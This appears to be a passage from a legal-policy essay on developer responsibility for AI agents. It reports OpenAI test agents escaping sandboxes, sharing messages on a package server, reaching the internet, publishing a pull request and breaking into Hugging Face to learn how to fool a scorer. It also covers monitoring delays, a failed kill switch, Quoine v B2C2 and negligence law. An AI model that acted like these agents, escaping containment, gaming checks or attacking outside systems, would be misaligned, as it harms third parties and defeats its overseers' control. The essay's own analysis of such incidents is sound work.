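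This was mild damage, but OpenAI could not undo it by closing the pull request. If the model had published a customer's records, closing the page would not have undone that either. Restricting access to a few employees limits how many people can start a run, but not whom the run affects. CyberScoop reported that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was also for internal research and was used by only a small number of OpenAI staff. Employees may also give a model access to more systems than customers would. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from November 2026, notes that OpenAI's staff can connect models to the internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure.

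Staged release also depends on stopping an agent in time. The International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted in NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*, warns that agents' autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm. Under the rules that Help Net Security described in August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were supposed to pause the activity. The two periods add up to an hour, about as long as the model needed to find its way out during the speedrun.

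OpenAI has sometimes reacted faster. When a model in training reached the internet in September, the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch failed. By November, OpenAI had a central control that could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a command, according to IT之家, but someone must first decide to give that command.

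Outsiders also have to rely on OpenAI's account of its own failures. The company chose which incidents to describe, graded their severity and decided when the model was safe enough to use again. Prime Intellect's post shows that the pull request was public by 14 May, more than nine weeks before OpenAI explained it in the report. During that time, OpenAI announced the model's success in mathematics. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of that breach. If they don't, a developer could see similar failures in an internal model without having to report them in Europe.

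### What a duty of care would require

Under a duty of care, a staged release could still produce surprises, but the developer would have to take reasonable steps to keep them small and to protect people who never agreed to take part. For a model like OpenAI's, the developer would start by running tests as long as the sessions it intends to allow, and by counting both failed and successful attempts to get round restrictions.

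The developer would also have to limit what the agent can reach. OpenAI tried to keep its model off GitHub, but one barrier was evidently not enough for a model that would spend an hour looking for a gap. A more careful trial would keep credentials and private data out of the sandbox in case it failed. It would also require a person to approve any public post or permanent deletion beforehand, since an alert half an hour later would come too late to stop strangers from reading a post. The person who gives approval should not be the one waiting for the result.

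Help Net Security reports that OpenAI estimates its expanded monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers, and that tighter security has significantly delayed research. Despite these burdens, a developer would struggle to call continuous monitoring impractical, because OpenAI already does it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement from November, treats internal deployment as a stage with its own alignment tests and close monitoring.

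When an agent affects outsiders, the developer should promptly tell them what happened and help fix it. In the speedrun, a note on the pull request saying that an unreleased model had written it would have taken almost no effort and would have let others interpret the later records correctly.

The developer should also decide in advance which events will stop the trial and what evidence will allow it to restart. Otherwise, thezvi warns, a company can keep patching individual incidents while the underlying tendency remains. Each incident also changes what the developer can claim not to have foreseen. Until the pull request, OpenAI could say that it had never seen a model spend an hour escaping a sandbox to publish its work. It then had to plan for a model that might do the same to reach something more valuable.

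## The warnings before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI had not told them to do this and did not find out until 20 July. But its staff had seen related behaviour in the same research environment in late May, late June and early July. Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the break-in depends largely on what its staff knew at each of those times.

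### The test

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. Each task specifies a weakness in a program, and the agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access. They could install software through an internal package server, which many of them shared. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking to measure what the models could do without them. Most of the agents in the break-in ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist at long tasks and collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

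### What OpenAI's staff knew, and when

OpenAI's report gives this sequence of events:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training began leaving each other notes on the package server | OpenAI doesn't report that anyone noticed |
| 26 May | Agents reached the public internet | Around this date, a team saw an agent using the notes and cases of forbidden internet access |
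| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the package server | An alert on 27 June led responders to the run, but on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by the agents made the server unavailable | Responders discovered the compromise and took the server offline |
| 7 July | A new set of ExploitGym runs began | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
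| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
| 19 July | Agents gained wider access to OpenAI's own systems | An alert went off, and about five and a half hours later responders began stopping the runs |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in and began containment |

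The first note came from an agent whose training task depended on a file it could not reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file and wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found the notes and added their own requests. Within two weeks, information from these exchanges had helped agents get onto the internet.

On 27 June, the responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff thought the run could continue, and OpenAI does not explain why. It went on for another week, until the server failed.

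The response on 5 July was much stronger. OpenAI withdrew the login that the agents had shared, blocked the weak points it had found and told the server's manufacturer about the flaw. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. The responders had known about the board for more than a week, and another team had seen agents using it in May. Agents were on the internet again less than two days after the repaired server came online.

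Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, which are different failings. The leaders did not know about the message board because their staff's findings did not reach them. The on-call staff knew about it on 27 June but made the wrong decision, which better detection alone would not have prevented.

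Months before the break-in, two employees also emailed OpenAI's executives a more general warning that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time. The newspaper saw the messages, but the employees spoke anonymously and the article gives no exact dates. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

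### What outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study what the agents had done. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Once the attack sped up, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined in, although they recognised it was outside their task.

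The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry and could remove non-public information from the published report, though the investigators state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. Because they had roughly 1,300 long transcripts to examine, they delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

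The inquiry is strong evidence of what the agents did in July, but it reveals little about what OpenAI should have known beforehand. Almost all the data dated from 7 July or later, and OpenAI's handling of the earlier alerts was not among the seven questions the investigators agreed to answer. For that, the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account and on employees who spoke to the press. More may come out. CyberScoop reported in August that 15 state attorneys general had asked OpenAI for further details and that Alabama's had issued a subpoena.

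### Why the break-in was hard to foresee

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some tasks were impossible, the models kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew the models away from their assigned goal.

The agents also escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the package server, separate from the one OpenAI had found and blocked a few days earlier. OpenAI could not have searched for this specific flaw or predicted the step that used it.

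Communication between the agents would have made any forecast based on testing them one at a time unreliable. To use invented figures, if one agent in 10,000 would find a way out on its own, a developer that launched 20,000 isolated agents would expect about two escapes. But if those two agents can tell the others how they did it, the number of escapes depends mainly on how many agents read the message. The developer's forecast could then be too low by a factor of several hundred, even if it had measured the original rate perfectly.

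According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject data obtained in the wrong way. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI had never implemented that check. A careful tester might have expected the agents to steal answers and guarded against that, but it is hard to imagine a tester predicting that they would break into another company to get past a check that did not exist.

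The scale surprised one of the investigators, who had assumed at first that only a few agents were involved. She came to the case from outside and had not seen the reports from May and June, so her surprise shows what a well-informed stranger would have expected. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI could have foreseen, because the company's responders had known since 27 June that agents were exchanging messages during the test.

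### Why OpenAI had reason to expect something like it

All these surprises concern the particular steps or the number of agents. It was much easier to foresee that agents in this test might attack computers they had no permission to use.

One reason is reward hacking, or scoring well on a task by a method its designers did not intend. OpenAI describes it as a long-standing problem that affects all current leading models, and the company's own research on it goes back a decade. OpenAI had fixed most of the cases it had seen, but it knew it would not catch them all. In a test of hacking ability, an agent that looks for a way to cheat already has the skills to break into a system that might help it.

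Impossible tasks made cheating more likely. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be attacked through the specified weakness. OpenAI found in its investigation that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board.

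An agent that rarely gives up on a task with no honest solution will probably try dishonest ones. This was already visible in the training tasks in May, when the agents started leaving notes because they could not get the files they needed. OpenAI could have limited how long agents worked on tasks that no model had ever solved, without predicting what they would do with the extra time. The drawback of such a limit is that it is often difficult to tell whether a task is impossible or just very hard, and developers learn the most about a new model from the hardest tasks.

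OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the safeguards that block hacking, because otherwise the test would have measured the safeguards as much as the model. But without them, the company depended more on its other barriers. Some precautions would have interfered less with the measurement. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the harness and instructions from its commercial coding product, which tell the model to stay within bounds. The tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. It isn't clear how much this would have changed the models' test scores.

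Monitoring is an easier case, because a monitor that only reads an agent's reasoning and actions does not reduce its abilities. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too optimistic, since OpenAI expanded the monitor after learning what to look for. It also assumes that someone would have acted on the alert, which did not happen on 27 June.

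These facts weaken OpenAI's description of a rare coincidence. By 7 July, the company had trained the model to be persistent, staff had twice seen agents using a message board, and about a fifth of the test consisted of tasks that no model had solved. These were lasting features of the experiment, so it took no bad luck for them to occur together. The large number of agents also made an escape more likely. If each of 20,000 agents had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of escaping, the chance that at least one would escape would be 86 per cent.

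### How each warning changed what OpenAI could foresee

Before May, OpenAI could foresee this kind of harm only in broad terms. Its Preparedness Framework contained a general warning about undermined safeguards. That warning would have justified some precautions in a hacking test, but it did not point to this server, this model or an attack on an outside company.

Assuming nobody had read the notes of 12 and 13 May, they didn't affect what OpenAI foresaw, but they added to what it could have found by looking. On 13 May, one agent used someone else's Hugging Face account to search for its missing file, and on 26 May agents used other people's accounts to create material on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this activity with the July incident. It doesn't say whether any employee noticed the activity at the time, but if one did, the choice of Hugging Face as a victim in July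 was not entirely new to the company.

Around 26 May, a team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. From then on, OpenAI could foresee from its own experience that agents might leave their sandboxes and share what they had learned. The pull request in the NanoGPT speedrun, public by mid-May, was further evidence of this risk. OpenAI could not tell from this evidence how often it would happen, but it could have started counting such incidents.

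Only after the break-in did OpenAI review records of the models' reasoning from a training run that had contributed to the main model. During training, the model had probed its surroundings beyond the permitted limits more and more often. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI could have examined those records before July, so the rate of such behaviour was partly foreseeable, though the company had not foreseen it. OpenAI admits that hindsight improved its search, and a review in June would probably have found fewer cases.

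The alert of 27 June was much closer to what happened in July than the earlier warnings were. It came from ExploitGym itself, and the responders found agents using the package server to reach systems outside their task. Staff had now seen agents in this evaluation do such things, though they still had no way of knowing which system the agents would reach next.

By 5 July, responders had found that agents had taken administrator control of a server. This showed that the advice to let the run continue had been a mistake, so it should have made staff more cautious about the next decision. When OpenAI resumed the evaluations two days later, it could foresee that agents might again break into a system they had no right to enter. It could not have foreseen the new flaw, that the target would be Hugging Face, or that 700 agents would take part. It had not measured how often agents escaped, but it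 could hardly treat an escape as a one-in-a-million event when agents in the previous runs had just taken over a server.

OpenAI's best defence of its decision on 7 July is that it had rebuilt the server and removed the login that made the June attack possible, as a company normally would after an intrusion. But these repairs closed known routes without changing the agents' tendency to look for new ones. Agents had found a way out in May and a way to take over the server in June, so a third route was a realistic possibility. Even without knowing where the next flaw was, OpenAI could have removed the path from the sandboxes to any outside network, or had someone watch the first day's runs with the authority to stop them.

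A second defence is that the only known victim before July was OpenAI, and that damage to the company's own server is a different kind of harm from damage to a stranger. This would be convincing if the agents had never left OpenAI's network. But a team had seen them reach the internet in May, so it was easy to foresee that they might harm someone else there.

OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It thereby admits that the information existed and that the company could have acted on it. But OpenAI adds that it says this with hindsight, and it doesn't identify the signals, so it does not admit that reasonable staff would have acted. That caution seems justified for the notes of 12 May, but it is less persuasive for 27 June, when staff identified the run responsible and considered whether to stop it.

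Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, predicts that the employees' ignored emails would be the leading exhibit in any lawsuit over the agents. He compares them to the scandal over the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car with a dangerously placed fuel tank. In the best-known Pinto trial, the jury heard about crash tests that had exposed the fault in the tank. The later warnings, the alert of 27 June and the discovery of 5 July, are closer to those tests than the emails are, because they showed staff what the agents could do. The emails concerned monitoring in general, so they show that OpenAI knew it might fail to notice trouble.

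### Disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google

Other AI companies soon reported similar events. By 10 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and British government researchers had disclosed that some models cheated when asked to show their hacking skills, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026). In September, The New York Times reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had disclosed cases in which their most advanced AI left its test environment and attacked other computer systems without the company's knowledge.

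These disclosures do little to show that OpenAI should have expected the break-in, unless it had learned of the other cases before July. They do give some support to the view that OpenAI was not solely to blame. California sued the company in November, alleging that it had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An OpenAI spokesman told NPR (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026) that the state was singling out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who criticises OpenAI, told The New York Times that poor security and careless training made the problem partly OpenAI's own, though he thought other companies were not much better.

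The spokesman's answer makes any later claim of surprise less credible, because if every major laboratory has identified the problem, none of them can say it did not know agents might behave this way. Before the summer of 2026, a developer whose own agents had never left a sandbox could argue that the danger was theoretical. Since then, a developer that tests a capable agent's hacking skills has had public warning that the agent may escape and attack outsiders, even if it has found nothing unusual in its own records.

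The press accounts are a limited warning because they leave out how many runs ended safely, so readers can't work out how often such incidents happen. They also concern a particular kind of harm. A company that builds an agent for accounting firms learns little from them about whether its agent will delete a folder of tax receipts. The 290 public reports of agents misusing files are a much more relevant warning for that company.

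If warnings make harm foreseeable, and responsibility depends only on what a developer actually knew, developers would have a dangerous incentive to avoid warnings. A company that did not monitor its agents, for example, would have had no alert on 27 June to explain. The incentive is weaker if responsibility depends on what a careful developer would have discovered, because such a developer would monitor its own agents and read what its competitors had published about theirs.

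## Whose knowledge counts when a program acts, in Quoine v B2C2

OpenAI and its critics can argue about what its staff knew before the break-in. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that with some machines nobody can ever know enough to be responsible. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they control it.
2. They control it only if they can predict how it will behave.
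3. The makers and operators of a machine that learns cannot predict how it will behave.
4. They are therefore not responsible for what it does. The machine cannot be responsible either, so nobody is.

Matthias called this a "responsibility gap". *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) quotes his claim that the manufacturer or operator "is in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour". He meant machines that adapt beyond their original programming. The model inside an AI agent usually doesn't change after training, but his claim still applies because the developer cannot predict which steps the agent will take on a stranger's server.

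Anyone who rejects Matthias's conclusion has to reject one of his first three steps. A Singapore court faced a related problem when two companies' programs made a deal that no sensible person would have accepted. The judges had to decide whose knowledge determined whether the deal was binding.

### The trades of 19 April 2017

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned a cryptocurrency exchange owned by Quoine, a Singapore company. Quoine also made most of the standing offers to buy and sell on its exchange, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. B2C2, an English company, traded there through software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost single-handedly.

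Boonen's software calculated its prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. He realised that the exchange might one day have too few offers, which would make the software fail, so he gave it a fallback price for selling ether for bitcoin. He started with a very high figure, cut it to 50 bitcoin per ether, and settled on 10. In April 2017 the market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether.

On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to make the matching changes to its pricing program. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped making offers. It raised no alarm because its error notifications were off. Over the next six days, the existing offers ran out.

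On the night of 19 April, the shortage of offers distorted the exchange's calculation of what two customers owed. Both had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software treated them as unable to repay and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, instead of the roughly 12 it would have received at the market rate. The exchange did not check whether the customers could pay. One owed about 3,000 bitcoin after the trades but had only about 13.5.

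Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, pointing to a term in Quoine's own conditions that made a completed order irreversible.

### What the majority decided

Quoine's main defence was that its two customers had bought by mistake. Singapore law has two rules on mistakes by one side. At common law, a contract is void, as if it had never existed, when one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows it. Under equity, a more flexible body of law that judges developed to prevent injustice, a court can set a contract aside if the other party only ought to have known of the mistake but also behaved unconscionably.

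Both rules depend on what somebody knew when the contract was made, and nobody at B2C2 knew that these contracts were being made. The Singapore Court of Appeal did not think this prevented a contract. It relied partly on an English case in which insurers were bound by policies their software had issued automatically, even before they knew about them. In the same way, companies that trade through programs accept in advance whatever bargains the programs make within their programmed limits. Contract law can therefore hold a company to an action that none of its staff predicted, so it already differs somewhat from Matthias's view.

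Four of the five judges decided the contract claim in B2C2's favour. They held that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was a mistake about the circumstances and not about a term of the contract. This was enough to defeat the common-law argument, but the majority also considered B2C2's knowledge in case it mattered.

The majority looked to the programmer's knowledge when a program was deterministic. Such a program does only what its programmer set it to do, so a court can work backwards from the result to the programmer's reasons. That knowledge counts from the programming until the programs make the contract, so the test covers someone who learns of a mistake later and leaves the program running to profit from it.

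The programmer need not have foreseen the details. "Programmers are not expected to be prophets", the majority wrote, and the type of mistake is what matters in law. The question was whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept his fallback price, and whether he was trying to exploit that.

The majority found that Boonen had neither the knowledge nor the aim. The trial judge had accepted that he chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in strange market conditions. Boonen thought trades at that price were unlikely and hadn't considered in any detail how they might happen. At 6.15 on the morning after the trades, he sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought the email showed surprise, and in any case it came after the relevant period.

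The majority was stricter in applying its test than in stating it. It said that Boonen would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events", beginning with the fault in Quoine's program and ending with the trades. That comes close to demanding foresight of the particular chain of events, which the majority had just called unnecessary. The type of mistake, a customer paying 250 times the market price because something has broken, was much simpler. According to the trial judge, Boonen knew that somebody's error was one possible cause of such a trade. B2C2 won because Boonen did not think error was the only possible cause.

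### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, thought the court should ask what any reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades and the state of the market. Boonen had already answered that question in his email. Mance would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades, provided this did not hurt innocent third parties.

Mance objected that the majority's test was almost impossible to satisfy, because Boonen would have needed either to foresee what happened or to believe that every conceivable trade at his price must be an error. Mance did not accept that people who use computers agree to be bound by obvious malfunctions, writing that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords". He also did not think that Quoine's carelessness should decide the matter, because a mouse chewing through a cable could have produced the same trades without anyone being at fault.

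The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade without a final human check. If a court asks what people would have done had they looked at the deal, it gives the parties a check they never bargained for. This point is serious in a fast market, where others quickly come to rely on a trade. B2C2's software had resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades.

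Mance's argument is more convincing when the price is 250 times too high, since no honest trader plans on keeping such a windfall. His test would be harder to apply if the price were 30 per cent too high, because traders could dispute whether a reasonable person would have seen a mistake or just a bad deal.

### An agent whose programmer chose no price

The majority defined a deterministic program as one that always gives the same output for the same input, and also described it as doing just what its programmer told it to do. Boonen's software fitted both descriptions, but an AI agent can fit the first without fitting the second. With a fixed seed, the agent's run is repeatable but still not predictable, and nobody has written its responses. The second description is what justified examining Boonen's state of mind, because he had typed in the number 10. The trial judge expected the law to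 develop further for AI that could be "said to have a mind of its own".

Suppose a furniture dealer tells an agent to sell 200 used chairs for the best price it can get. A buyer wants to offer $4,000 for all of them, but the buyer's agent misreads the listing and offers $4,000 for each. The dealer's agent writes in its log that the offer is probably an error, then accepts it.

If a court asks only what the programmer knew, the sale will probably stand, because the model's developer has never heard of these chairs. The log entry makes the mistake obvious, but the dealer was at lunch and no person had read it. The less people decide in advance, the harder it becomes to challenge the bargain. The Singapore Court of Appeal quoted two commentators, Low and Mik, who had warned that automated traders might become immune to the law of mistake in much this way. The court solved this by looking back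 at how the programmer had designed the program to respond, but nobody designed the model's response in the chair sale.

Boonen was a director of B2C2, so the judges could treat his knowledge as the company's. The developer of a language model is not a party to the sale of the chairs, so a court would need another reason to attribute the developer's knowledge to the dealer. The person most like Boonen is whoever wrote the dealer's instructions. If that person told the agent to look for mispriced offers and accept them before the buyer noticed, the majority's test would easily cover the dealer.

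The majority's focus on types of mistake might help the buyer a little. If the developer's tests had shown the agent knowingly accepting mistaken offers in 2 per cent of negotiations, the developer would know both the type of mistake and its rate. But the legal test also requires an attempt to take advantage, and selling a product with a known fault isn't clearly such an attempt, particularly when the profit goes to the customer.

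The rule about timing is more useful, because it doesn't depend on the program being deterministic. A dealer that reads about the chairs on Monday and leaves the agent running to profit from more such errors can hardly claim ignorance of a similar sale on Friday. Singapore law also treats wilful blindness as actual knowledge, so a dealer that turned off the log to avoid finding out would probably be in the same position. Mance's test would need no adjustment, because any reasonable dealer would recognise $4,000 for a $20 chair as a mistake, whatever the agent wrote in its log.

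*Quoine* is a contract case, and contract law treats ignorance differently from negligence law. In *Quoine*, ignorance helped B2C2 keep its bargain. According to an earlier Singapore decision that Mance quoted, parties to a contract owe each other no duty of care. In negligence, a defendant may be liable for a danger it did not know about if a careful one would have discovered it. Boonen's success is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to a developer whose agent deleted a client's files. Even in *Quoine*, the exchange was liable for cancelling trades its staff had not foreseen, because it had promised that completed orders would stand.

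### Replies to Matthias

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash but is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink and drive. A developer that releases an agent it knows to be unpredictable could be responsible in the same way, because it fully controlled the decision to release the agent, even though it didn't control the agent's sixth step on the accounting firm's server.

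Mukherjee and Chang propose a way for courts to trace responsibility to such choices. A court would examine an AI system's goals, predictions and safety measures in place of the intent, foresight and care it looks for in a person. It would then map how developers, deployers and users had each shaped the system's behaviour. The AI would not become a legal person, and its behaviour would serve as evidence about the people behind it. Abungu's argument from design choices in negligence law has a similar aim.

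Tracing works only if people had some idea of what might follow when they made the earlier decision, as drunk drivers do because everyone knows what alcohol does to driving. If a developer had to foresee the particular deletion, Matthias's gap would move back to the day of release. If a vague sense that something might go wrong were enough, every manufacturer would be responsible for everything its products did. The reply therefore depends on developers foreseeing the kind of harm. OpenAI foresaw one kind when it warned that "clean the folder" could lead to data loss, but tracing is much weaker for a kind of harm that nobody has thought of. An agent's predictions can't substitute for a person's foresight, so the log entry about the chairs, though good evidence of what the agent's model had predicted, is almost no evidence of what any person foresaw.

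Another reply to Matthias is that control does not require prediction. A company that stores explosives in a residential street cannot predict whether they will go off, but it can be held responsible for putting the neighbours at risk. A developer likewise controls the size of a risk without knowing which run will go wrong. In the earlier invented example of about five unwanted deletions a day, making the agent ask before every deletion might cut the number to one without anyone having to predict any of the five.

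But the risk may have been reasonable. Suppose the developer measured it, reduced it as far as was practical and warned its customers, and the accounting firm's clients still lost their receipts. The law could make the developer pay for the loss even if the developer had done nothing wrong. If a second developer took the same risk and its agent happened to delete nothing, the two would deserve the same blame for the risk, and it is hard to say who deserves blame for the deletion itself. This rejoinder seems right about blame, but it matters much less to clients who mainly want compensation.

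Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. People have always relied on helpers they couldn't fully predict, such as dogs and employees, and have found ways of answering for them. On this view, if everyone involved took proper care and harm still occurred, it was an accident, and no responsibility is missing because nobody did anything wrong.

The trouble with this view is that agents take over work from people who could be blamed. If an employee of the accounting firm had deleted "old_exports" without opening it, they would have had to explain why. When an agent does the same thing, the firm may call it bad luck. A company could then avoid blame for carelessness by automating the job. This is a strong objection to leaving the law as it is, but it doesn't show that the gap in responsibility is permanent. The law can make someone responsible before the work starts, as it does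 with the owners of dangerous animals.

### How people assign cause and blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States to judge an invented case. A man named Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides on its own to hack hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Participants rated each party separately, from 0 to 100, on how far it caused the loss and how much blame it deserved, so the parties' scores don't have to add up to 100.

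In the first study, 50 participants gave the AI an average of 80 for cause and 78 for blame, against 42 and 45 for Brown. Later studies, with about 160 participants each, changed the story. In some versions Brown explicitly told the AI to hack the bank, and in some the participants also learned about the developer:

| Version of the story | User (cause / blame) | AI (cause / blame) | Developer (cause / blame) |
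|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 / 50 | 80 / 74 | not mentioned |
| User tells the AI to hack | 82 / 87 | 62 / 47 | not mentioned |
| User asks for money, developer failed to test adequately | 38 / 36 | 73 / 68 | 82 / 82 |
| User tells the AI to hack, developer ignored its test results | 86 / 88 | 54 / 49 | 78 / 78 |

When Brown's request was innocent, adding a careless developer significantly lowered Brown's scores but left the AI's largely unchanged. Brown's scores fell even though, in the new version, he went shopping and left the AI unsupervised. The developer scored at least as high as the AI for cause, though the difference was not statistically significant. The result for blame is less clear because Carro and Lagnado, in discussing this version, call the AI "significantly more blameworthy" without saying than whom. The average scores fit that description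 if the comparison is with Brown, but not if it is with the developer.

Participants blamed the developer about equally for ignoring bad test results and for failing to test properly. They did rate the harm as more foreseeable for the developer with the test results, at 81 against about 62 for the other. If jurors think the same way, a developer would gain little by avoiding tests to stay ignorant. However, the user's request also differed between the two versions, which may have affected the ratings.

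Carro and Lagnado conclude that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, since people still hold humans responsible when an AI has chosen the means. The results do suggest that the public will find a human to blame, but Matthias's argument is about whether such blame is fair, which a survey can't settle. The story also made the developer easy to blame, because participants read that its tests fell short of current technical standards and that, according to experts, proper tests could have anticipated the failure. Matthias's argument is most troubling when a developer ran every reasonable test and found nothing, and none of the five studies included such a case.

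## How negligence law could treat harms whose path nobody foresaw

Abungu imagines a hospital that lets an AI agent schedule treatments and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. Abungu uses the case to show how a negligence claim against the agent's developer could fail in an American court before anyone examined how careful the developer had been. The developer would argue that it built the agent for efficient scheduling, that the error came from an interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and that no reasonable developer could have anticipated it. All of this could be true, but whether it defeats the claim depends largely on how the court describes what went wrong.

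### How broadly to describe the harm

Suppose the agent demoted the patient because a referring clinic had typed "urgent" in a comment box and left the urgency field blank. At least four descriptions then fit the death:

| Description of the harm | Could the developer have foreseen it before release? |
|---|---|
| An AI agent injures somebody | Yes, but so could anyone |
| A scheduling agent ranks a patient too low, and the delay injures the patient | Yes, because ranking patients is the agent's job and any method of ranking makes mistakes |
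| A scheduling agent overlooks an urgent case because a record is incomplete | Probably, if the developer had tried the agent on realistic records |
| This agent demotes this patient after reading this clinic's comment | No |

Each side will prefer the description that helps it. All four are accurate, so a court can't choose between them on the facts alone, and two judges could decide the same case differently.

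One sensible way for a court to choose a description of the harm is to ask what a precaution would have had to guard against. If a nurse had to approve every demotion of a critical patient, the patient would probably have lived whatever the agent's reason was, so the court can leave the comment box out of the description. "An AI agent injures somebody" is too broad, because a developer couldn't tell from it what precaution to take.

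American courts already describe harm broadly when they decide whether somebody was careless. In an example Abungu borrows from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, two friends drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

Courts can be just as generous on proximate cause, where a common test is whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". In one old case, a collision sent a railway engine round a circular track until it injured a passenger in a second crash, and the court held that the injury was foreseeable. Another court held that a bystander's death was foreseeable when a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell as the taxi was being removed. Both chains of events are stranger than a scheduling error. Even so, Abungu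 lists an unexpected chain of events among the reasons claims can fail on proximate cause, so a developer has some legal support if it argues that its agent's path was unusual.

### Who decides what was foreseeable

A judge decides whether the developer owed a duty, while a jury usually decides breach and proximate cause. If the judge finds no duty, the developer never has to explain its testing to a jury.

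The judges in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, a 1928 New York case, disagreed about whether foreseeability belongs to duty or to proximate cause. A railway guard accidentally knocked down a passenger's package of fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. The majority held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen harm to her. The dissenting judge thought that everyone owes a general duty of care, and that foreseeability was part of proximate cause, where a jury could consider it.

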